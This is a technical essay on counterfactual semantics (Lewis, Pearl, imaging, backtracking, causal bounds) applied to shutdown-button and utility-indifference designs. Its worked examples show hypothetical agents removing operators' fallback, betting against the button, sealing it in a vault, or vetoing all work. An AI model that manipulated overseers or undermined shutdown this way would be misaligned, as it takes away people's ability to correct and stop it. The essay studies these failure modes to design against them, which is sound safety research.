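The impossibility proof uses the example of a courier and two warring countries to show that any indifferent agent makes some bad bets. Two conditions conflict in this example. Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer higher expected utility when two actions make a press equally likely. Weak indifference requires it to prefer an action that does better both given a press and given no press.

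Weak indifference is hard to give up because it follows from sane pure bets and the simpler requirement that two actions are equally good if they have the same expected utility given a press and the same expected utility given no press. An agent that violates this requirement cares about how likely a press is.

This doesn't justify accepting the bet on whether the button matches people's intention. Accepting and declining make a press equally likely, and declining is better by 1 unit both given a press and given no press. An agent that accepts violates both conditions, although the proof only forces it to violate one. The 2015 agent of Soares and colleagues, which uses ordinary conditioning, would decline because, given that the button is unpressed, people didn't intend to press it and the bet loses. The do-operator therefore causes this particular mistake.

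Redefining indifference in terms of interventions would not get rid of every bad bet. In the courier example, the agent's payoff depends only on where it sends the courier, which bet he carries and who wins. Setting the winner by intervention therefore gives the same payoffs as conditioning on the winner, so the agent's preferences still form a circle and it must still make some bad bets. It also makes bets against people's intention because of the missing link.

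### Two subagents

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses interventions differently. The proposed system has two subagents. One maximises $U_N$ assuming an intervention will keep the button up, and the other maximises $U_S$ assuming an intervention will push it down. Either subagent can veto any action, and the system then takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent is certain of the button's state, so each is willing to bet all its influence on it. They agree that the first will control what happens next if the button stays up, and the second will if it goes down. Before then, neither accepts a plan that it expects to be worse than the default. The second should therefore veto any successor that would ignore a shutdown command. The authors were least confident of their claim that neither subagent would try to manipulate the button.

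A reader challenged that claim with three equally likely scenarios. People press the button in the first and don't press it in the second, and both subagents have a utility of 0 in each. In the third, the AI wins control of the button, and the first subagent has a utility of 6 and the second −6. If the subagents agree to leave the button unpressed in the third scenario instead of pressing it, the first's expected utility given an unpressed button rises from 0 to 3, and the second's given a pressed button rises from −3 to 0. Both therefore have a reason to agree. The reply was that these are conditional expectations. Under an intervention, the third scenario has a probability of 1/3 for each subagent whatever they agree to do with the button, so their expected utilities stay at 2 and −2 and neither gains from the agreement.

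The reader accepted this but raised another problem. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, but neither expects people to press it. They might prefer to keep it in a vault surrounded by sensors, where nobody can cut the wires or block the camera. Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged that their design doesn't make the system keep the button working or its operators alive.

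The veto also causes problems. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the default is to do nothing, the subagent that wants shutdown may be content to veto everything. A reader added that this subagent might block an investment that loses 1 unit now and earns 10 in every later period, because it is sure there will be no later periods. The reply was that the subagents have different utility functions, so a loss for one need not be a loss for the other. The designers still have to find a function $U_S$ that permits useful work.

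The first reply in the thread points out that the proposal also has the problem of bad bets, because the system will bet that the button is unrelated to people pressing it. The suggested patch is a third subagent that has no preferences about what the system does and uses the original causal model to try to make money in the system's internal betting market. This could correct the system's probabilities, but the commenter who suggested it had no argument either way on whether the third subagent would restore an incentive to influence the button.

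Nobody in the thread discusses people's fallback, but the failed-button numbers apply here too. The subagent that expects the button to stay up assigns a value of 9 to removing the fallback and 6.8 to leaving it in place. The other subagent expects the button to go down, so it doesn't expect anyone to need the bombs, and it will veto the plan only if $U_S$ counts the manipulation itself as a loss.

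## How far the two accounts agree

Lewis's ranking and Pearl's three-step method give the same numbers in both test cases. They agree because, when a causal model has no feedback and the antecedent only sets variables to particular values, some ordering of worlds always gives the same results as the equations. The accounts differ when the antecedent contains "or" or "not".

### Comparing the axioms

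In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl compared the two accounts by their axioms, the rules that hold in every case. One shared rule, composition, lets us add to a counterfactual's antecedent anything that would have been true anyway. For example, if the agent would have finished its work and the lights would have been on had the button stayed up, then the agent would have finished its work had the button stayed up and the lights been on.

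Another rule, reversibility, holds in Pearl's models but not always in Lewis's. With the antecedent in square brackets, it reads:

$$[X=x,\,W=w]\;Y=y \;\text{ and }\; [X=x,\,Y=y]\;W=w \;\Rightarrow\; [X=x]\;Y=y$$

In words, suppose that once $X$ is set to $x$, setting $W$ to $w$ gives $Y=y$, and setting $Y$ to $y$ gives $W=w$. Then setting $X$ to $x$ is enough to give $Y=y$.

Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, constructs an ordering of worlds that breaks this rule. We can retell his example with three facts, all false in the actual world: people want to stop the agent, they press the button, and the agent stops. In the closest other world, people want to stop the agent but nothing else changes. In the next closest, all three facts are true. Every other world is further away. The ordering then makes all of these true:

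- If people had wanted to stop the agent and had pressed the button, it would have stopped.
- If people had wanted to stop the agent and it had stopped, they would have pressed the button.
- If people had wanted to stop the agent, they would not have pressed the button and it would not have stopped.

No causal model without feedback can produce this combination. If the button affects the agent, stopping the agent by hand has no effect on the button. The second statement can therefore be true only if people who want to stop the agent press the button anyway, which contradicts the third. If instead the agent's stopping affects the button, the first statement contradicts the third in the same way.

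Galles and Pearl concluded that for recursive models, meaning models without feedback, the causal framework adds no restrictions to Lewis's. Halpern points out that reversibility is such a restriction. Pearl told him that "recursive" was meant to apply to both sides of the comparison, but nobody had defined a recursive closest-world structure, so Halpern did. In his definition, each antecedent must have a unique closest world, and there must be an order of the variables in which supposing a change to a later variable never alters an earlier one. He then proved that the same formulas in their shared language are valid in recursive causal models and recursive closest-world structures. To turn a causal model into an ordering of worlds by closeness, we treat every assignment of values to the variables as a world. The closest world where $X=x$ is then the solution of the equations after we replace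 the equation for $X$ with $X=x$.

The proof shows that some ordering of worlds matches the equations, but not that this ordering is Lewis's ranked list or that it measures similarity in any ordinary sense. For a designer, this mainly means that switching formalisms won't repair a bad compensation term. If intervening on the button leads to the bombs in the equations, the corresponding ordering gives the same result.

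The agreement also depends on there being no feedback. Galles and Pearl's argument would also apply to models with feedback, as long as the equations always have exactly one solution. Halpern found such a model with three variables, which we can picture as silent alarms. If the first had rung, the second would have rung but not the third. If the second had rung, the third would have rung but not the first. If the third had rung, the first would have rung but not the second.

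No ordering of worlds can produce these verdicts. If the first alarm rings in a closest world where at least one alarm rings, that world is also a closest world where the first rings, so the second rings there and the third is silent. But it is then also a closest world where the second rings, so the third must ring, which is a contradiction. Starting with the second or third alarm leads to a contradiction in the same way.

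None of the three statements contains "or", but the argument relies on the supposition that at least one alarm rings. The axiomatic version requires the rule that if C would have held under A and also under B, then C would have held under "A or B". Galles and Pearl had set aside an axiom about "or" as irrelevant because their language could not express it. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that requires a model like the one with the alarms, so the exception probably matters little for shutdown buttons.

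### The do-operator as imaging

Imaging, which moves each world's probability to the closest worlds where the antecedent holds, leaves open which worlds those are and how to divide the probability among ties. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, shows that imaging gives the same probabilities as the do-operator if we add two rules:

1. Worlds with the same history are equally close. The history here includes every variable that the action doesn't affect.
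2. Equally close worlds receive probability in proportion to what they had before.

Write $z$ for the history, $y$ for the variables that the action may affect, and $x^*$ for the value we set. The world $(x^*, y, z)$ keeps its own probability and receives a share of the probability from worlds with the same history where $X$ had another value:

$$P(x^*,y,z) + P(y \mid x^*,z)\,P(X \neq x^*,z) = P(y \mid x^*,z)\,P(z)$$

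The right-hand side is the probability of that world under $do(X=x^*)$.

In the failed-button case, suppose the button fails once in a hundred presses and people want to stop the agent with probability 0.4. They then push a working button with probability 0.396 and a failed one with probability 0.004. Their intention is part of the history, since the button doesn't affect it. Imaging on an unpressed button therefore moves the whole 0.396 to the failed-button world, giving that world a probability of 0.4 and the agent a value of 6.8. Conditioning spreads the same 0.396 over all the worlds where the button is up, so the failed-button world gets only about 0.007. If the button never fails, the second rule has no earlier probabilities to use, and we need the equations to know what people would do.

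The second rule fixes the case of the biased coin tossed after a press, because proportional shares give the correct compensated total of 1, where equal shares gave 5. But the first rule requires a list of what the action affects, which is the same causal information that Schaffer's repair needed. Imaging reproduces the do-operator only after we build a causal model into the notion of closeness.

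Designers also have to decide which real event counts as setting the button to "up". *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this decision can be circular. If a model's own definition of an intervention determines which actions count as interventions, then every model that fits the passive observations passes every experimental test. Designers who want to test their model of how people respond to a button that doesn't work should therefore choose the action beforehand, such as secretly disconnecting a wire.

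### "Or" and "not" in the antecedent

To intervene on a variable, we need a value to set it to. The shutdown button has only two positions, so "not pressed" specifies the value. When a variable has more than two possible values, ruling one out leaves several to choose from. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, takes the example of Einstein, who said that if he were not a physicist he would probably be a musician. We can use Pearl's method to work out what follows if we make Einstein a musician or a barber, but not to decide which to make him.

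This matters when designers want to penalize an agent for harm. Suppose an agent has cut the wire to its shutdown button, when it could instead have left the button alone or locked the room the button is in. People could have stopped the agent only if it had left the button alone. Cutting the wire is worth 2 to people, leaving the button alone 10, and locking the room 0. The designers set the penalty by subtracting the value of cutting the wire from the value of what would have happened otherwise. The penalty is 8 if the agent would have left the button alone, but if it would have locked the room, it receives a reward of 2.

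There are several ways to extend the semantics to this antecedent, and they disagree:

| How to read "had it not cut the wire" | Would people have been able to stop the agent? |
|---|---|
| It takes the closest other action | Yes or no, depending on the ordering |
| The consequent must hold for every other action | Neither "yes" nor "no" is true |
| The consequent must hold for some other action | "Yes" and "no" are both true |
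| Weight the other actions by their earlier probabilities | With some probability between 0 and 1 |

Halpern and Pass (2025) adopt the third reading in *Causality Without Causal Models* for a technical purpose, and admit that it seems ad hoc. In their example, a variable $Y$ copies $X$, which is 0 but could be 1 or 2. On this reading, if $X$ had not been 0, $Y$ would have been 1, and it would also have been 2, although no ordering of worlds can make both claims true.

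The fourth reading is the natural extension of Pearl's two rules, but it gives the agent an incentive to become more likely to do something worse, because that reduces the penalty for cutting the wire. Suppose the agent initially had a 0.6 chance of cutting the wire, a 0.3 chance of locking the room and a 0.1 chance of leaving the button alone. Without the cut, locking the room gets a weight of 0.75 and the average value is 2.5, so the penalty for cutting the wire is only 0.5.

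Pearl has a different worry about this extension, which he illustrates with a taxi example. A diner regrets a meal at the first restaurant in town and wishes the driver had been told to go to either of the other two. Drivers' overall probabilities of choosing the three restaurants are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which suggests even odds between the second and third. But the probabilities would be the same if a tenth of drivers always went to the third, while the rest chose the first eight times in nine and otherwise the second. A driver told to avoid the first restaurant would then go to the second with probability 0.9. Structural models leave such questions unanswered, which Pearl considers a useful warning. That seems right for a designer, who can avoid the problem by naming the alternative action in the specification.

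Causal claims raise the same difficulty. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and it explodes. On the standard definition for causal models, his running away caused the explosion, because some sequence of digits would have defused the bomb. If we instead consider what he would have entered in the closest world where he stayed, his running away caused the explosion only if he knew the code. Halpern and Pass find the second answer more reasonable here, but prefer the first if the code has only one digit. Günther's *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* extends causal models to antecedents with "or", because some causes seem to be disjunctive.

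### The two-switches experiment

Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion tested how people understand such antecedents in 2018. Their participants read about a light with two switches, A and B, which is on whenever both switches are in the same position. Both are up, so the light is on. Each participant judged a sentence true, false or indeterminate. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, report the results:

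| Sentence | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| If B was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 22% | 32% | 47% |

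These figures exclude the 38% of participants who misjudged a control sentence about both switches being down.

"A or B was down" and "A and B were not both up" describe the same positions of the switches, but people judged the two sentences very differently. This counts against any theory that lets us replace an antecedent with a logically equivalent one. The low figure for "not both up" also counts against closest-world theories. Any closest world where the switches are not both up is either a closest world with A down or a closest world with B down. If the light is off in all of those, the fourth sentence must be true on these theories. The three alarms required the same rule about "or".

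Pearl's own semantics makes no prediction about the last three sentences, so the experiment doesn't support it either. But Halpern and Pass quote an extension of it from Briggs, on which "if A or B" requires the consequent to hold under A, under B and under both together. The light is on when both switches are down, so this rule makes the third sentence false, although 69% of people called it true.

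Ciardelli and colleagues proposed their own causal theory, which sets aside the facts that make the antecedent false, and whatever depends on them, and requires the consequent to hold in every remaining case. For "not both up", one of those cases has both switches down, so the sentence isn't true. Lassiter objects that this requirement is too strict. When 90,000 fans have come to a concert, it seems true that if not all of them had come, there would still have been a lot of people. Under the theory, that sentence isn't true, because one remaining case is an empty stadium.

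Lassiter's remedy is to weight the cases by their probability. Suppose two riflemen have orders to shoot a prisoner, and each rifle independently jams one time in ten. Given that they don't both fire, the chance that neither does is 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, so the prisoner would very probably still have died. Nothing in the switches story makes one case more likely than another, and with equal weights the light would be off with probability 2/3, which might explain why so many people answered "indeterminate".

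Romoli and colleagues defend the closest-worlds account by attributing the effect to the word "not". They repeated the test with twins on a see-saw and also asked participants to pick pictures of what the antecedent described. After "if Arthur was on the right", 11% picked a picture with both twins on the right. About half did after "if Arthur was not on the left", and about three quarters did after "if Arthur and Bill were not both on the left". So a single "not" is enough to bring extra possibilities to mind. In their account, "not" introduces several alternatives, and the counterfactual has to hold in the closest worlds for each one.

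This defence is plausible, but it keeps the closest-worlds account by giving up the substitution of logically equivalent antecedents. A designer doesn't need to settle the linguistic question, only to know that readers won't agree on what a specification means if it contains "not both".

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Two frameworks from 2025 bring the accounts closer still. Halpern and Pass define causation for any model that has counterfactuals. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and there is some fact C such that, if A had not happened and C had still held, B would not have happened. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause. If the facts that can serve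 as C are suitably chosen, this definition agrees with the standard one in causal models and in the closest-world structures that correspond to them.

The other framework, from *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), starts from Lewis's account. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues describe each world by a list of facts and a list of causal laws, and use both lists to compare how close worlds are to the actual one. One world is at least as close as another if it keeps every actual law that the other keeps, and differs from the actual facts only where the other differs too. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the list of laws. For graphs without feedback, they recover a standard definition of actual cause without interventions.

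A program can compute the ordering of $10^{30}$ histories from the lists, so nobody has to write it out. The computation can still be hard. The paper proves that checking a statement is PSPACE-complete, which probably means it takes exponential time in the worst cases.

Their rule shows what remains to be chosen in the failed-button case. Suppose that there are two laws. The button goes down exactly when people want to stop the agent, and they fetch the bombs exactly when they want to stop it and the button is up. In fact they wanted to stop it and pressed the button. Three worlds tie as closest among those where the button stayed up:

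| Do people want to stop the agent? | Laws kept | Do they fetch the bombs? | $U_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | No | 10 |
| Yes | Only the law about the bombs | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Neither | No | 10 |

None of these worlds is closer than the others, because each one loses something that another keeps. To get a single amount of compensation, the designer has to add to the antecedent. "If the button had stayed up and both laws had held" selects the first world and gives a compensation of 10. "If the button had stayed up, people had still wanted to stop the agent, and the law about the bombs had held" selects the second and gives 2. Both counterfactuals are legitimate in the same logic, so the designer has to choose between them by the behaviour each one rewards.

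## What the causal graph leaves undetermined

Pearl's three-step method needs equations, but a causal graph shows only which variables directly affect which others. Two designers can agree on every arrow and every probability and still calculate different compensation for the same button press because they use different equations. They may also disagree about which way an arrow points or which variables to include.

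### Copying, inverting and ignoring

Armstrong described the simplest case in a post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*. A and B are each true or false, and A affects B. Whatever value A has, B has the same value with probability 3/4. Suppose both turn out to be true. Would B have been false if A had been false?

Two boxes each take A as input and output B. The first copies its input three quarters of the time and inverts it otherwise. If its output matches its input, it must have copied, so B would certainly have changed if A had. The second copies its input half the time and otherwise outputs the result of a fair coin toss. Its output also matches its input three quarters of the time, because half of the tosses match by chance. If the output matches, the probability that the box copied is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so B would have changed with probability 2/3 if A had.

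There are boxes in between. If a box copies with probability $c$, the other probabilities follow:

| What the box does | Probability |
|---|---|
| Copies A | $c$ |
| Inverts A | $c - 1/2$ |
| Always outputs "true" | $3/4 - c$ |
| Always outputs "false" | $3/4 - c$ |

None of these can be negative, so $c$ lies between 1/2 and 3/4. After a match, the probability that B would have changed is $c/(3/4) = 4c/3$, which runs from 2/3 to 1. A mismatch means that the box either inverted its input or ignored it. The probability that B would have changed is then $4c - 2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

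A reader replied that Pearl's approach avoids the ambiguity by putting all the uncertainty in exogenous variables. For the first box, an exogenous variable Y is true with probability 3/4, and B copies A if Y is true and inverts it if Y is false. The second box needs a different exogenous variable with three values, which make B copy A, be true, or be false. Armstrong answered that he had been modelling the problem this way, but without a theoretical justification.

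The reply shows where to write the missing information, but not how to get it. Each trial has only one value of A, so we never see what the box would have done with the other. Choosing A at random doesn't help, however many trials we run, because both boxes match 3/4 of the time for either input. To tell the boxes apart, we would have to open them or find a way to repeat a trial with the same exogenous values and a different input.

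Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such data can establish. If nothing else affects both A and B, and A makes B more likely, the probability that B would have been false without A, given that both were true, is at least

$$\frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{3/4 - 1/4}{3/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The upper limit for the puzzle is 1, and these limits are provably the narrowest possible without further assumptions. One common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the box never inverts. It forces $c$ to be 1/2 and gives exactly 2/3. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone, and courts have relied on the same arithmetic. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, and nothing else explains the link, then an exposed patient who fell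 ill would more likely than not have stayed well without the exposure.

### When the mixture changes the compensation

Suppose that the agent is working on a project worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It succeeds with probability 3/4 if the button stays up. After a press, people finish the job by hand and succeed with probability 1/4. This is Armstrong's puzzle, with "button up" as A and "project succeeds" as B. The compensated total after a press depends on the mixture:

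| Mixture | Total if people fail | Total if people succeed | Average after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 3/4, invert 1/4 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Copy 1/2, each constant 1/4 | 6.67 | 10 | 7.5 |

The average is the same in both rows and for every mixture in between. An agent that chooses its actions before the press therefore has the same incentives whichever mixture the designers assume. Its expected utility depends only on $E[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed})]$, which experiments can measure. Designers can avoid the question by fixing the total at 7.5 when people press, however the project turns out.

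The mixture does matter if the total depends on the recorded result and the agent can still influence that result. The agent then gains by spoiling people's work in the first row and by helping them in the second. In a full calculation, a result the agent has arranged would not count as evidence about the mechanism, but the designers would have to include the agent's interference in the model.

The mixture also matters if a rule counts losses but not gains. Suppose that designers charge an agent 10 whenever a project fails but would have succeeded without the agent's action, and give it no credit for the opposite case. If the action has the same effect as the press, the expected charge is $10c$, which lies between 5 and 7.5 depending on the mixture. The charge varies because the rule ignores the gains that would have balanced the difference.

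### Decision processes with the same statistics

The same ambiguity affects the environments in which people train and test agents. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of these environments. Each turn, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state.

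In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) distinguished two ways for POMDPs to be alike. Two POMDPs are equivalent if no agent could tell them apart by acting in them, and counterfactually equivalent if even several agents sharing one run of the environment could not. Agents sharing a run face the same chance outcomes, so if two of them take the same action in the same state on the same turn, they move to the same next state.

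In his example, an agent chooses one of two actions, and each action leads to outcome 0 or outcome 1 with equal probability. In one environment, separate coin tosses determine the results of the two actions. In another, a single hidden toss at the start determines both, so both actions would lead to the same outcome. The environments are equivalent because a lone agent sees even odds in both. They are not counterfactually equivalent, because if two agents shared a run and took different actions, they would get different outcomes half the time in the first environment and never in the second.

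Armstrong then proved that for any fixed number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty is in the starting state. The starting state specifies how every chance event would turn out, including those after actions the agent never takes. This theorem supports the reader's earlier advice about exogenous variables. The general construction has 488,281,250 states for the two-action example, though Armstrong also gives a version with 8.

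The theorem preserves the original environment's counterfactuals, but those depend on a convention. Armstrong's formula draws the result of each action independently. In the copy and invert puzzle, this makes the probability of copying $3/4 \times 3/4 = 9/16$, so B would have changed with probability 3/4 after a match, rather than 2/3 or 1. Independent draws are a natural default for a simulator but an assumption about a real system, and a designer who wants a different answer must add hidden starting states that link the results.

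### Which way the arrow points

Reversing an arrow can change what an intervention cuts. In Armstrong's example, a man on trial has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part in a brawl. If membership led him to the brawl, the graph has arrows from "gang" to both "brawl" and "tattoo". Setting "brawl" to "no" cuts the arrow into "brawl", and by Pearl's three steps he would still have been in the gang and had the tattoo. If the brawl was instead the gang's initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from "brawl" to "gang". The intervention doesn't cut that arrow, so without the brawl he would not have joined the gang or had the tattoo.

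A shutdown signal can have the same problem. Suppose the agent shuts down whenever a lamp is lit. Records show that the lamp is lit 40% of the time, and that these are exactly the times when the operators want the agent stopped. Everything else is as in the failed-button case. The designers base the compensation on what would have happened if the lamp had stayed dark:

| Direction of the arrow | Leave the fallback | Remove it |
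|---|---|---|
| The operators light the lamp when they want a stop | 6.8 | 9 |
| A sensor lights the lamp, and the operators then want a stop | 10 | 9 |

The records are identical in both rows. In the first row, the operators still have their wish when the lamp is dark, so the agent removes the fallback. In the second, the wish never arises, and the agent leaves the fallback alone.

Armstrong draws the stronger conclusion that causal counterfactuals depend on details of the graph that we can fill in in several equivalent ways. He argues that most laws of physics work equally well backwards in time, so many arrows can point in several directions. The usual reply is that experiments can settle the direction. Someone can light the lamp by hand on randomly chosen days and see whether the operators start wanting a stop. This tests whether the lamp affects what they want, even if every molecule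 in the control room obeys reversible laws.

This reply risks the circularity described earlier, because someone must decide what counts as lighting the lamp and doing nothing else. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has data on two quantities that fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution, centred on 0. (If B caused A, the average of A would move to 2.5.) Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have changed A as well. When he tries another method and gets the distribution she predicted, she declares that she was right, though she accepted only the action that agreed with her prediction.

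One remedy in the paper is to treat every action in the test as a perfect intervention, one that disconnects the variables it sets from all their causes. A result that no perfect intervention could produce then refutes the model. But someone may then reject a good model because of a clumsy experiment.

The interventionists have the stronger argument, at least for lamps and buttons. Whether a brawl was an initiation ceremony is a fact about the gang, and the two graphs aren't equivalent descriptions of it. Armstrong is right that the answer depends on the graph, and an agent that learns its graph only from records could get the direction of causation wrong. But designers can find out which way the lamp works by experimenting, whereas no amount of ordinary experimenting would reveal the mixture inside Armstrong's box.

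### Which variable to change

In a shutdown, people come to want the agent stopped, decide to act, and press the button, which sends a signal that turns the agent off. "If the agent had not been shut down" could mean changing any of these events. In the earlier failed-button case, changing the press or the signal leads to the bombs, but changing the wish to stop the agent doesn't.

A designer can also hide the problem by using fewer variables. Suppose the graph replaces the whole chain with a single variable, "people stop the agent". This graph fits every record of a working button. When the variable is set to "no", the agent gets 10 if it leaves the fallback in place and 9 if it removes the fallback, so it leaves the fallback in place. An agent that models the longer chain, which fits the same records, gets 6.8 for leaving the fallback in place and 9 for removing it, so it removes it. A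 system that starts with the crude model and learns more about people could therefore start manipulating them, even though nobody has changed its utility function.

The crude variable isn't safe either, because setting it to "no" is ambiguous. It could mean changing people's minds or jamming the button, which have different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in medicine. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have different relationships to heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until we specify which kind to raise.

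### The agent's own node

The compensation term also assumes that the agent compares its possible actions, and this comparison again requires choosing what to change. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

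Anna Salamon's post *Decision theory* points out that the recommendation from Pearl's method depends on which node we change. If we change only the action, the contents of the closed box stay the same, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. If we instead change the physical circuitry that produces the action, the predictor's forecast changes too. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000. A third option, used in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), is to change the output of the agent's algorithm, which changes the actions of every other agent running the same algorithm.

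A counterfactual can change one agent's circuitry or the output of the algorithm that the agent runs. These give different results when an agent faces an exact copy of itself and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the counterfactual changes only the agent's circuitry, the copy's choice stays the same, so the agent defects. If it changes the algorithm's output, both choices change together, so the agent cooperates.

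MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put these options into one formal framework by giving each variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. An agent can intervene on its decision or on its decision rule, the mechanism that produces the decision. They say one can learn the effects of a decision by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment, and the effects of a decision rule by randomly assigning rules. They know of no experiment, even in principle, that would show the effects of changing an algorithm's output wherever it runs, because nobody has a formal theory of causation between logical facts.

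This choice affects shutdown too. Suppose inspectors read the agent's program in advance and will want to stop it only if they find it would remove their fallback. Let $q$ be the probability that they have decided to stop it. An agent that changes only its action treats $q$ as fixed. Leaving the fallback is worth $10 - 8q$ and removing it is worth 9, so the agent removes it whenever $q$ is above 1/8. An agent that expects the inspectors to stop it therefore has a reason to do what would justify their decision. But if the agent changes its disposition, their decision changes as well. Being disposed to leave the fallback alone is worth 10 and being disposed to remove it is worth 9, so the agent leaves the fallback alone. A related proposal compares whole policies instead of single actions, to make the reward independent of what the agent does.

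### Bounds over every compatible model

One can bound the answer without choosing a model. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) defines the best possible bounds as the lowest and highest answers among all models that reproduce the data and satisfy the stated assumptions. As in Armstrong's puzzle, the calculation lists every way each variable could respond to its causes, then varies the probabilities of those responses. In general, this is a hard optimisation problem. For graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes, the paper proves exactly when a single linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, gives the best bounds.

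Other recent methods need less information or cover more cases. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, use only the variable ordering implied by the counterfactual question, without a causal graph. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that, given experimental and observational data, a set of simple formulas bounds probabilities like the one in Armstrong's puzzle as tightly as possible in all dimensions.

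Bounds can be too wide to be useful, especially over many steps. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which a system is observed moving from one state to another. The question is where it would have gone from a different starting state, which normally leads to two destinations with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 for each destination. Gumbel-max, a popular ready-made causal model, gives 0.35 and 0.65. The paper instead narrows the bounds with two assumptions. The first is that the outcome changes only if the new situation favours some other outcome more strongly than the one observed. The second is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely from the other starting state, and an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely.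 Together they give exactly 0.4 and 0.6. Both assumptions are plausible, but the precision comes entirely from them.

The follow-up by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, shows how limited the benefit of more data can be. In a simulated navigation task, the true value of a policy was 333. The lower and upper bounds estimated from 10,000 recorded paths averaged 183 and 398, and those from a million paths averaged 241 and 389. With the exact transition probabilities, the bounds were still 249 and 387, a gap that comes entirely from not knowing the causal model.

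The same paper compares plans chosen to do best in the worst compatible model with plans chosen by assuming the Gumbel-max model. In a task called Frozen Lake, the first group had an average worst-case value of 34.6 and the second −4.8. The comparison favours the first method because it scores plans on the quantity that method maximises, but it shows how much worse a plan can do if it was chosen using the wrong causal model.

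For the compensation term, caution works in only one of the two test cases. Suppose the designers know only that if the button had stayed up in the cases where it was pressed, $U_N$ would have been between 0 and 10. The agent also knows that removing the fallback would guarantee it 9.

| Case | Leave things alone | Interfere | Agent using the lowest value | Agent using the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
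| Coin | 5 | 5 to 10, less the cost of the arm | Watches | Builds the arm |
| Failed button | 6 to 10 | 9 | Removes the fallback | Leaves the fallback |

The cautious agent removes the fallback because it can't rule out the bombs, and manipulating people is a way to be certain. The optimistic agent leaves people alone but builds the arm, since for all it knows the coin would have landed heads if the button had stayed up. If the agents learn that the button has no effect on the coin, the arm's value narrows to 5, which corrects the optimistic agent's mistake. If they learn what people do when the button fails, the value of leaving the fallback narrows to 6.8, and then both agents remove it.

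## Letting the causes of the antecedent change

In the failed-button case, the agent removes people's fallback whenever the imagined world keeps their decision to press and changes only the button. Backtracking lets that decision change too. We suppose that the button stayed up and ask what must have been different beforehand, given that every cause still has its usual effects. This gives the right answer in the failed-button case, but in the coin case the agent can suppose that the coin landed heads, so it may build the arm again.

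### Why the past usually stays fixed

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory where one stop signal has halted two production lines. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? With the do-operator, we set line A to "running" and leave the signal on, so line B still stops. If we backtrack, line A could only have kept running if the signal had been off, so line B would have kept running too.

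In a deterministic model, nothing can go differently unless the laws or the background conditions change. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, point out that Lewis's small miracles and Pearl's interventions both change the laws. Pearl wrote that his reading of counterfactuals "suppresses abductive inferences (or backtracking)" from the antecedent.

Both had good reasons to avoid backtracking. Someone deciding whether to switch off the lights wants to know what would happen as a result, not what a dark house would indicate. Backtracking would also undermine Lewis's account of causation. If the family would have been out had the lights been off, the account would count the lights being on as a cause of the family being home.

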